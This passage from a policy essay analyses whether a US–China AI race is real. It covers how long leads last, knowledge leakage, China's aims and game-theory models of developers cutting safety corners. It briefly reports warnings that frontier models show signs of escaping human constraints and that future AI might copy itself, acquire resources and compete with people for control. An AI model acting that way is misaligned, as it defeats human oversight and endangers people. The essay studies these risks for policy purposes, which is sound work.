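*The AI Race Isn't Real*, by law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), argues that almost any lead will be temporary. The space race had a clear end when Americans landed on the Moon, but AI companies can always build a better model. In the past, countries have copied each other's weapons fairly quickly. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a military lead can last only if the leader conquers its rival, destroys the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatens it with annihilation.

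Anthropic agrees that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and expects a continuing contest for advantage. Aschenbrenner does imagine something like an end, but hopes to reach it through a bargain. Once China could see it was going to lose, the United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept limits on dangerous technology. The bargain is much better than conquest, but China would presumably accept it only because it feared something worse, so it comes close to the third option Arbel and Tokson describe.

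The history of the atomic bomb gives the sceptics some support. Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, points out that the United States couldn't keep its monopoly on the bomb. The monopoly lasted from 1945 to 1949, and American leaders didn't use it to stop the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. So a country can hold an overwhelming weapon for years without making its advantage permanent. But another government might act differently, as might a leader who expected the advantage to last only months.

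There may also be no level of AI that lets a country dominate every rival below it. Advocates of racing tend to assume there is one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) suggests that dominance more plausibly depends on the size of the lead. In its example, a country with level 30 AI could dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. If so, reaching superintelligence a little before China would bring no decisive advantage.

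### How knowledge leaks

AI companies learn quickly from each other, so the leader's progress can help its followers advance. Arbel and Tokson's best example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It was the company's first reasoning model, a type that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release proved that the approach worked, so competitors could invest in it with much less risk. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

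Knowledge also spreads through papers, staff and spies. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Companies poach each other's researchers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, so that they could train their own models on the answers. Stealing a model's weights could be even faster. It would let a rival catch up in a day, at least if the rival also had the chips and skills to use them. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, experts generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, and only a company at the top level could keep out a determined, well-resourced state.

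Arbel and Tokson discuss two leads that have lasted for decades, one in stealth aircraft and the other in extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light to print the finest patterns on chips. Both depend on specialised factories, enormous investment and tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and can't easily write down. They think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, online services and people who change jobs.

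But lithography is part of the AI contest, since the companies that make the best AI chips use those machines and China can't buy them. The ideas behind AI models spread quickly, but the ability to make the chips hardly spreads at all. This is consistent with measurements that put Chinese models about half a year behind and one of China's largest data centres about two years behind. An American lead in chips could last much longer than a lead in any one model.

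Aschenbrenner accepts that secrets leak. He thinks someone could explain the main algorithmic discoveries in a one-hour call, and that Chinese engineers already have the practical skill to use them. He reaches the opposite conclusion to Arbel and Tokson's, that the United States must urgently lock down its laboratories. This is a good argument for better security, but not for building AI faster. If secrets leak as easily as he believes, speeding up the laboratories would also speed up China.

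*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that America's large advantages in money and chips haven't produced a lasting gap in capability. This slightly overstates the case, because American models have stayed ahead since 2023, though by a small margin.

### Whether customers get locked in

A lead in sales might outlast a lead in technology. Facebook, for example, kept its users partly because their friends were there. Arbel and Tokson see little of this effect in AI, because people can switch to whichever model is cheaper or better, and the top companies change places on the leaderboards every month. They admit that both sides have strong arguments and that companies may yet find ways to keep their customers.

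Anthropic thinks countries that build their AI systems on American hardware and models now will be harder for China to win over later. This argument is more convincing for hardware than for models. A company can switch chatbots in an afternoon, but a government that has paid for a Huawei data centre will probably use it for years.

Weak lock-in also makes losing the lead less worrying. If customers switch suppliers as soon as a better one appears, American companies could win back the customers they lost. A policymaker can't consistently argue that customers would leave American suppliers immediately but stay with Chinese ones permanently.

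### Whether nuclear weapons would still deter

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so even an overwhelming advantage in other weapons might not let either country dominate the other. Arbel and Tokson note that many Chinese nuclear systems aren't connected to networks, which makes them hard to disable by hacking.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear deterrence. He thinks better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. Amodei is less sure, but suggests that AI might find submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches. He allows that all of this may be infeasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to assume it is.

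An attacker would need almost perfect reliability. If it had a 99% chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, and the attempts were independent, it would have only a 37% chance of destroying them all (0.99 to the hundredth power). Missile defences might stop whatever the surviving launchers fired, but the attacker couldn't properly test the whole plan in advance. Because failure could mean losing several cities, a leader would have to be very confident in an AI system to rely on it for such an attack.

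Drones and interceptors also have to be manufactured, and China has far more robots and suppliers than the United States. A country that led in AI but lagged in manufacturing might design the winning weapons but be unable to build enough of them. Aschenbrenner expects robots to solve this problem by building more robots, but someone would still have to make the first ones. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) treats the nuclear question as open. It also considers whether AGI would mainly give destructive power to more actors, in which case being first would offer less protection.

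### What a 12-month lag would be worth

People who agree about today's lag can disagree widely about its importance if they assume different doubling times for AI capability. Suppose China stays 12 months behind and capability doubles every six months. The leader is then two doublings ahead, so it is four times as capable. In this simple model, the leader's advantage is 2 raised to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time.

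Suppose AI speeds up research so much that capability doubles every two months. The same 12-month lag is then worth six doublings, which puts the leader 64 times ahead. But if copying cuts the lag to three months, the leader is only 1.5 doublings ahead, or about 2.8 times, which is a smaller advantage than it had before progress sped up. With China's actual average lag of seven months, the leader would be about 2.2 times ahead at the slower pace and 11 times ahead at the faster one.

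The larger gap takes time to open and may not last. If the leader speeds up first, its advantage grows from four times to 64 times over the next 12 months. China then reaches the same point and speeds up too, so the advantage stays at 64 times. If the leader runs into diminishing returns and stops improving, China catches up 12 months later. The lead would therefore be decisive only if rapid progress continued for a long time or the leader used its temporary advantage to stop China from catching up.

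The numbers are only illustrative, because AI capability has no natural unit. A model that is "64 times" as capable wouldn't necessarily give a country 64 times the military power, or even twice as much.

#### How much AI speeds up AI research

The doubling time matters most, and there are signs that AI is already speeding up research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent in February 2025. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Anthropic said at the time that full recursive self-improvement had not arrived and was not inevitable.

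Producing eight times as much code may speed up AI development by much less than eight times. If writing code took half the time needed to develop a model, doing it eight times faster would make the whole process only about 1.8 times as fast, because researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for chips to run them. As AI takes over more of the work, the overall speed could rise much further.

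Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity eventually limiting progress. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find this plausible for gains from more chips and data, but less certain for gains from better algorithms. Progress could accelerate for some time if each improvement makes the next one easier to find, but nobody knows whether that will happen.

#### How long copying takes

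The example of OpenAI's o1 suggests that a follower can match a public breakthrough in about four months. There is much less evidence about models that companies don't release. A Chinese company can't distil a model it has no access to, though a spy might steal it.

The average lag is slow to show changes in the lead. Analysts can't measure the lag on a new American model until a Chinese model matches it, so if American companies began to pull away today, the average might look normal for months.

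#### How quickly capability becomes military power

Aschenbrenner's own figures suggest that a lead of a few months wouldn't normally be decisive. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the usual speed, so a seven-month lead would equal about six years of military progress at the usual speed, far less than the 20 to 30 years that separated the armies in the Gulf War. The 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants would equal 10 to 20 years. Aschenbrenner says a lead of months would be decisive only if there were a rapid intelligence explosion, and for seven months to equal 20 years, progress would have to be about 34 times as fast as usual.

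The leading country would still have to turn designs into weapons, train people to use them and get them to the right places. Cyberattacks can skip many of these steps, so they are the most likely way for a short lead to do serious damage.

Doubts about a decisive advantage also change the reasons to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with invented payoffs. In the version that favours racing, a country that races alone gets 4 points, while two countries that both hold back get 3 each. They then reduce the 4 to a 3 because a decisive advantage is uncertain. Racing is now no better than restraint if the other country holds back, but it is still better than holding back and losing if the other country races. In this example, the case for racing depends on what China does.

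### If power comes from using AI

Ding has a different theory of why some countries become more powerful than others. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that a country gains power from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, mainly by using it widely. He studied more than ten such technologies and found that they took decades to spread. Electricity also changed armies gradually, mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than dramatic new weapons.

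In ChinAI, he uses this history to argue against Anthropic's claim that an army could field a new AI capability within weeks. He also cites an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any code themselves. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI-written work, and they had to reorganise their jobs around supervising AI agents. An army or a whole economy would presumably find such changes harder than three engineers did.

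If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the United States has less reason to hurry and more reason to worry about side effects. Chip controls might slow China for a few years but encourage it to build a chip industry that American officials could not restrict. That could be a good trade if the contest is decided by 2028, but a bad one if it lasts until 2040. Ding also mocks the deadlines. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic's scenarios are set in 2028. The shift is a fair reason to distrust exact dates, but a forecast that slips by a year or so may still be roughly right.

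The main weakness of Ding's argument is that AI could help with its own diffusion. Factories had to replace machinery and rearrange their floors to benefit from electricity, but an AI agent may be able to learn a company's existing software and do a job with few changes. A reader of Ding's newsletter complained that he was too dismissive of recursive self-improvement. Amodei accepts that many organisations will take years to adopt AI, but he expects start-ups to help them or replace them, and says that slow diffusion only gives people more time.

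Both could be right about different uses. A government can give a new model to a few hundred hackers at once, and they can use it that week, but retraining an army or rebuilding a power grid takes longer.

People who accept Ding's theory disagree about who is winning. Ding thinks China has a "diffusion deficit", and notes that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (Klaassen and McDonald, 2026) draws on his work and concludes that China may be years ahead, citing 18 fully automated port terminals, DeepSeek models in 260 hospitals, and a survey in which 72% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States.

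Their evidence is mixed. They say that China has passed Germany and Japan in robot density, but China ranks only 22nd in the world in the newest figures. A hospital that has installed DeepSeek may hardly use it. The difference in trust is large, though, and could matter a lot. If Klaassen and McDonald are right that people adopt AI when they trust it, weakening safety rules to move faster could slow adoption in America.

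### Several contests at different speeds

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre divide the competition into five races. The United States and China are competing to build the best AI, to use it in defence and intelligence, to use it across their economies, and to supply the rest of the world with it. The fifth is a race to the bottom on safety, which both should try to avoid. Kahl and Mitre think the United States has a narrow lead in building AI and a far more precarious position in the other races.

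They believe that China has a structural advantage in turning commercial technology into military power, because the state can order companies to cooperate. The Pentagon gets new models late, buys slowly and resists change. Ding disagrees. He says his forthcoming research shows that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and people between its military and civilian sectors. The dispute matters because Anthropic's near-parity scenario assumes that China would put AI to use faster.

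Calling all AI and robotics competition a race can make the problem look more urgent than it is. If a Chinese factory becomes more productive with AI, an American factory doesn't become less productive, and may get cheaper parts. Military and cyber competition is closer to a real race, since one side's gain can directly endanger the other. Kahl argues in *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, that neither country can achieve true dominance in technology.

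Their division is most useful for deciding what needs to happen quickly. Protecting laboratories from spies and giving defence agencies early access to new models are urgent on almost any view, and the government could do both without an emergency programme. Sales of data centres in Africa, Asia and Latin America also need attention soon, because the buyers may keep them for years. Retraining workers and putting AI into factories will take much longer, and depend more on steady funding than on speed. Exempting data centres from environmental review might help American companies train better models, but it wouldn't help a Pentagon office that can't get access to those models.

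## Whether China is racing for the same goal

By late 2026 the Chinese government was mostly trying to spread AI through its economy, while several leading Chinese AI companies openly wanted to build AGI. There was no public sign of a state project to reach superintelligence before the United States. This weakens the third premise of the crisis claim, that China seeks the same goal, but doesn't refute it, because Chinese leaders discuss such plans in private and could change course quickly.

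### What the government has planned

The AI+ Initiative is China's most comprehensive statement of AI policy. It follows the model of Internet+, a 2015 plan to bring the internet into one industry after another. The AI+ Initiative's most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with demographic problems, and Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in it. The programme to find jobs for humanoid robots is similarly practical.

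Under its 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes this cautious wording to mean that the government hasn't committed to any one approach. The wording is also mild for a goal that some Americans think will decide who dominates the world. In the state newspaper *People's Daily*, the National Development and Reform Commission compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. This is close to Jeffrey Ding's view that countries gain power from such technologies by using them widely.

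Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. He also told the journalist Derek Thompson, for *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), that AI is now "far and away the technology they care the most about". He thinks Americans judge every new development by whether it means AGI is close, while China's leaders look at the evidence without that conclusion in mind.

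Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, says Chinese developers are racing toward efficiency, adoption and physical integration. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this to the industry's constraints and Beijing's priorities. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, thinks spreading AI through the economy suits a country with strong industry, plenty of sector-specific data and many mid-level engineers, but few advanced chips.

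If Ng is right, China favours diffusion partly because it is short of chips, and it might become more interested in AGI if it had more of them. Supporters of export controls could then reasonably claim some credit for this focus on diffusion, which their critics cite as proof that China isn't racing.

But after Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, the Chinese government required its companies to get approval before buying any. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggesting that China had not yet bought any. If Beijing thought superintelligence was two years away, it would probably have bought as many as it could, but if it expected a contest lasting decades, it might well accept slower progress now to build up its own chipmakers.

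### What the companies want

The companies are more ambitious. According to a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is devoted to building AGI. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* reported that DeepSeek hoped to at least double every department, and that Zhipu, another leading developer, would spend the proceeds of its stock market listing on pursuing AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* notes that Alibaba's chief executive had already called AGI the company's main objective.

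Some Chinese developers also talk about recursive self-improvement. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which could direct its own improvement without human help. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute described himself to Thompson as an outlier for thinking that Chinese firms take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. His view looks less unusual now that so many companies state these aims publicly.

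Still, Liang was talking to investors, and a founder who wants their money has a reason to sound bold. Chinese developers also have much less to spend than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by the spring of 2026, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. That gap is stronger evidence about Zhipu's capacity than about its goals.

Chorzempa thinks the Chinese companies see themselves as fast followers that can let American companies solve the hard problems of security and alignment (making AI do what its developers intend) and then build on the results. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, described something similar at a conference in Beijing in January. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he says that Chinese teams quickly improve on methods others have proved, but too few people are willing to make very risky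 bets on new ones. A fast follower doesn't expect to finish first, but it could still be close enough behind to worry the leader.

Chinese scientists may also mean something different by AGI. Many Americans imagine a sudden explosion of intelligence inside data centres, while Qian finds that Chinese researchers tend to imagine slower progress that depends on robots and feedback from the physical world. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, both think true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. Qian suspects that each country imagines a future built from what it already has: chips in America and factories in China.

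Superintelligence gets less attention than AGI in China, but the discussion grew in 2026. In June, researchers at Fudan University published a report on the ethics of artificial superintelligence, or ASI (Yang 2026, *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*). In August, *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?*, an opinion article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai Global, described leading institutions and companies around the world as turning from AGI to superintelligence, though it also described many obstacles. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, was doubtful in 2025, telling reporters that by 2030 AI might surpass people in some respects but would probably fall far short in many others (The News International, *China’s Zhipu AI predicts full artificial superintelligence still decades away*).

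### What security officials and the armed forces want

American officials infer larger aims from Xi Jinping's statements and spending. The Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) describes him as trying to seize the innovation "high ground" and funding programmes to dominate future technologies. Testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) cites Chinese leaders' speeches to argue that Beijing wants the "commanding heights" of a new industrial revolution, from AI to quantum computing.

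If these interpretations are right, China is a serious rival. But AI is only one of the technologies it is pursuing, along with biotechnology, batteries and quantum computing. The commission also thinks Beijing wants to be self-sufficient and safe from American containment. China could have all these aims without believing that the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate the others.

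The clearest Chinese statements about a threat come from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Trivium China (2026) reports that in April 2026 he listed the technology contest between great powers among six kinds of threat to China, and pointed to AI's role in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran. His September essay was the first in which an official publicly set out the risks to China's national security of falling behind in AI, according to the Bulgarian news site Vesti, which retold a *Newsweek* report. Chen named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as dangers to Chinese infrastructure.

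This looks like a securitising move in which the Party's hold on power is what must survive. Chen put threats to "political security" first, including false messages spread with foreign AI models. Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that Chen didn't mention human extinction. Chen was worried about losing, but mostly to propaganda, hackers and spies.

China's armed forces also want AI. The Review Commission found in November 2026 that China was seeking Nvidia chips for military use. In April, Chen described using AI in war to combine intelligence, support decisions, recognise targets, fight and influence opinion. Any modern military would want AI for these purposes, and none of them requires superintelligence. Military buying is therefore weak evidence that China is racing to AGI, though it is good evidence of a dangerous rivalry.

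### The Qiushi essay and China's safety rules

On 16 November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). Qing wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The journal's website republished the passage in an excerpt on 27 November.

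The warning came after two years of official work on the subject. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* traces that work to a safety framework that China's internet regulator oversaw in 2024. The framework raised the possibility that future AI might copy itself, acquire resources and compete with people for control. The 2025 version added a possible sudden leap in intelligence, and a third version followed in September 2026. Xi told the World AI Conference in July that AI should "always remain under human control". In August Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader AI legislation.

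MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many such statements. MIRI, an American institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, has an obvious reason to hope they are sincere. The statements show that Chinese officials have considered the risk of losing control of AI, but not what Beijing would give up to prevent it.

Qing's essay calls for warning systems, emergency plans and firm safety limits, but also for room to experiment in industry. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down. For international cooperation, Qing would start with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, which are modest first steps against a threat to human survival. Qing also blames "individual countries" for treating too much of AI as a security matter and imposing repeated export controls, which have reduced trust between the great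 powers and held up work on military AI and joint risk assessment.

People could draw opposite conclusions from Qing's essay, because a government that fears an intelligence explosion might be readier to accept limits or might want to get there first. American history gives some reason to worry about the second possibility, since people who feared advanced AI founded both OpenAI and Anthropic. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the Party would wake up to AGI. The essay suggests that part of the Party has done so, but that doesn't mean the Party is mobilising to build it.

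### Why outsiders can't be sure

Chinese leaders don't publish their internal debates. Victor (2024), a former Pentagon analyst, writes in *China's Thickening Information Fog* that China has been a "hard target" for American intelligence since 1949. Even an authoritative article may express only its editors' opinion, and some readers interpreted Qing's essay that way.

Translation can also mislead. The Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and can suggest a tool with many uses rather than a machine that equals people at most mental work, so a line about AGI in a Chinese plan may sound more dramatic in English than it did to the official who wrote it. The phrase in Qing's essay that many translate as "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. With either translation, Qing's warning of a threat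 to human survival is explicit.

Plans can also change quickly. Graylin says neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. Within about a year, Chinese officials were pressing leading laboratories to adapt their models to domestic chips before releasing them. A state that can do this could also order companies to work together.

China's published plans are only weak evidence against the idea that Beijing is secretly racing to superintelligence. A racing government would still want AI in its factories, so it might publish much the same plans. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance of a secret race. If a racing government were 80% as likely to publish such plans as one that wasn't racing, the plans should lower that estimate only to about 17%. A racing government would have less reason to leave scarce chips scattered among rival companies.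 If it were only 30% as likely to do that, the same 20% would fall to about 7%. The percentages are invented, but they show why actions that would hinder a racing government are better evidence than documents.

### Signs of a state-led race

| Possible sign | Situation by late 2026 | Value as evidence of a race |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling chips from rival companies | No concerted effort in public view | High, because companies would lose a scarce resource |
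| A single national project | None in public view | High |
| Secrecy around leading researchers | Nothing like the secrecy around nuclear weapons | Fairly high, though companies also keep commercial secrets |
| Keeping the best models from foreigners | Regulators reportedly considered it | Moderate, because it could also prevent misuse |
| State control over chip purchases | Present | Low, because it has held companies back |
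| Military demand for AI chips | Present | Low, because armies have many other uses for them |

Pooling chips for one project would be the most revealing sign that China is racing for the same goal, because it could change China's position quickly. Of the H100-equivalents China can use, about 3.6 million are inside the country, by the Institute for Progress's count. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger imply that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million. If Beijing took over a third of the chips in China, it could match Colossus 2 in total computing power. But the chips vary in type and are spread across many sites, so engineers would struggle to make them work as one machine. Other companies would also lose the chips they use to serve customers, and someone would probably notice.

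As of May 2026, Transformer had found no concerted move to centralise compute in China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also finds none of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. DeepSeek's staff still write personal blogs, and the heads of rival laboratories debate each other at conferences. Graylin says Chinese AI companies compete with one another far more than they work together against America, but that the state can still direct them when it thinks important national interests are at stake.

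The most significant change may be in how China releases its models. Reuters reported on 7 July that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced ones, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Xi then spoke in favour of open source at the World AI Conference, and Moonshot let people download Kimi K3. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* considers three possible futures: companies keep releasing everything, they give their strongest models only to selected users, or the state takes over. A shift from full release to selected users could simply mean that China was worried about hackers, as Anthropic was when it restricted Mythos. A state takeover would be much stronger evidence of a race.

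### Whether talk of a race could start one

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a race to lasting dominance a "dangerous fiction" that could become true. American leaders say that whoever wins will dominate the loser permanently. Chinese leaders take this as a description of their fate if they lose, so they pool their computer chips and speed up their work. Americans then take the Chinese effort as proof that they were right. This is a security dilemma driven partly by words rather than weapons. Amodei's proposed entente would alarm any Chinese official who took its military side literally.

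Game theory shows when such fears would matter. Graylin thinks the contest is partly a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by cooperating but each may settle for a hare if he doubts the other. Suppose both countries get 4 points if they hold back and 2 if they both race. A country that races alone gets 3, and one that holds back while its rival races gets nothing. Racing becomes the better choice once a country thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other is racing, and American speeches could raise China's estimate above that level. If China put the chance at 20%, holding back would be worth 3.2 points on average and racing 2.8, but at 50%, holding back would be worth 2 and racing 2.5.

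Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5 points, because the winner gains a decisive strategic advantage. The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so reassuring speeches achieve little. Sheehan believes the prisoner's dilemma is real but doubts that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. Sharing that doubt gives people more reason to worry about rhetoric.

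Some evidence suggests that Chinese technologists are reacting to what Americans say. In September 2026 a DeepSeek engineer, Liu Shengyu, wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as serious as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He gave this as a reason for staying at DeepSeek. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, reports that his post got sympathetic coverage in Chinese media and overwhelming support online. She thinks Chinese technologists once believed they shared ideals and business sense with their American counterparts, and are now furious to learn that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War.

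Liu also had a commercial reason. He expects AI to do his job as well as he can within a year, and wrote that other companies would build it even if he stopped. That competition between companies would continue even if American politicians stopped talking about China.

Officials and state media cite American statements too, but often for a different purpose. Global Times's *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* accused people in Washington of exaggerating a "China AI threat" to justify more chip controls. In Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026), Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responds to American warnings about AI's dangers by calling for stronger safeguards and a larger role for the United Nations. These examples and the complaint in Shanghai about the first line of Trump's Action Plan show resentment and a harder political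 debate, but they don't show that Beijing has changed its AI programme because of anything an American said.

Zhang's article also gives a reason to doubt that speeches alone would have that effect. She finds that political analysts in Beijing distrust what American leaders say about their beliefs, and look instead at company accounts and opinion polls to explain what those leaders do. Chip controls probably influence these analysts more than slogans do. If so, a president who spoke more gently but kept tightening the controls might not reassure them much.

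### Whether intentions matter

The best reply to all this is that a Chinese company could build a dangerous model without any national race. If Moonshot, trying only to please its customers, built a model as good at hacking as Mythos, Chinese spies could use it just as well as one from a secret government laboratory. Amodei argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Party will pull ahead. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, already calls China's advanced AI a serious and growing threat to American security.

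This is right about hacking, and it is a good reason to protect American networks whatever Xi wants, but it is a weaker argument for racing to superintelligence. Chinese companies that progress largely by following American ones would probably slow down somewhat if the American companies did, because they would have fewer proven methods to adopt and fewer new models to copy. Qian also warns that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements.

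China's intentions matter mainly because they would shape its response to American policy. If Beijing mainly wants economic growth and protection from foreign pressure, it might agree to limits on the most dangerous systems as long as it could keep using AI in its factories and hospitals. But if it has secretly decided to reach superintelligence first, it could sign the same agreement and keep working towards it. An agreement would therefore need checks on chips and data centres, which inspectors can count.

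## How urgency can lead developers and states to take more risk

Safety work takes time, and a developer that fears losing a race may skip some of it to finish sooner. Its rivals may then do the same, until all of them are running risks that none of them wanted. This matters for the fifth premise of the crisis claim, that exceptional measures would do more good than harm, because an emergency programme meant to protect the United States could make a disaster more likely. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose, helps show when this would happen.

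### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that later researchers often start from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a *capability*, which is its skill at building AI, and chooses a *safety level* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works safely rather than causing a disaster.

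Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its *enmity* towards that rival. A team with no enmity doesn't care who wins, as long as the AI is safe, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and know nothing about their own or each other's capability, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Both start out completely safe. If one team lowers its safety level by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%, which raises its expected payoff by about 0.01. The added risk of disaster lowers that payoff by only about half as much, because the team's AI can cause a disaster only if the team wins. Both teams therefore keep cutting safety until they reach a level of 0.5, where the loss from a further cut would equal the gain. Each team still has an even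 chance of winning, but the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50%.

The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

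Lower enmity makes every case safer. Adding teams usually increases the danger, because each team is less likely to win and so bears less of the risk it creates. But adding teams can reduce the danger when capability matters much more than the speed gained by skipping precautions, and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams skip precautions, and a weak team is unlikely to win against several rivals. If capabilities range from 0 to 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%.

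Surprisingly, the teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that discovers it is barely ahead has a strong reason to cut corners. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

These results depend on some strong assumptions. In the model, precautions always slow a team down, although in reality customers may prefer a more reliable AI. The model also allows only the winner to cause a disaster, which is too optimistic if the runner-up builds an equally dangerous AI a few months later. Finally, the teams choose their safety levels once and can't bargain, so the model leaves out treaties, regulation and later changes of mind.

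### A two-player example

A simpler game shows how much risk-taking depends on what people think of a rival's victory. Two equally capable players each choose to take care or rush. The winner's AI is always safe if the winner took care, and safe 80% of the time if the winner rushed. A player who rushes always beats one who takes care, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. Each player values their own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and the rival's safe win at *v*, which equals 1 minus enmity.

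| One player's average result | Rival takes care | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes care, *v* = 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Rushes, *v* = 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Takes care, *v* = 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Rushes, *v* = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

When *v* is 0.2 and both players take care, each gets half of 1 plus half of 0.2, or 0.6. A player who rushes against a careful rival gets 0.8, and one who takes care against a hasty rival gets only 0.16. Rushing is better whatever the rival does, so both rush and get 0.48. That is 0.12 less than if both had taken care, and there is now a 20% chance of disaster.

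When *v* is 0.8, each player gets 0.9 if both take care, and neither gains by rushing instead. Both rushing is also stable, because a player who slows down alone drops from 0.72 to 0.64. The better choice therefore depends on how much a player trusts the rival, and taking care is better if the player thinks the rival is less than about 56% likely to rush.

The technology is the same in both versions, which differ only in how bad each player thinks it would be for the other to win. A government that comes to see a rival's victory as catastrophic therefore has more reason to rush, even if the technology hasn't changed. A player will break a careful truce if the chance of disaster from rushing is below (1 − *v*)/2, which is 10% when *v* is 0.8 and 40% when *v* is 0.2. If a player thinks the rival's win would be worse than a disaster, and puts *v* at −0.5, it will accept up to a 75% chance of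 disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left such extreme enmity out of their model, but some Americans expressed a similar view during the Cold War when they said "Better dead than Red".

Both players will rush even if only one of them thinks this way. If American leaders put *v* at 0.2 and Chinese leaders put it at 0.8, the Americans will rush whatever China does, and China will then do better by rushing too.

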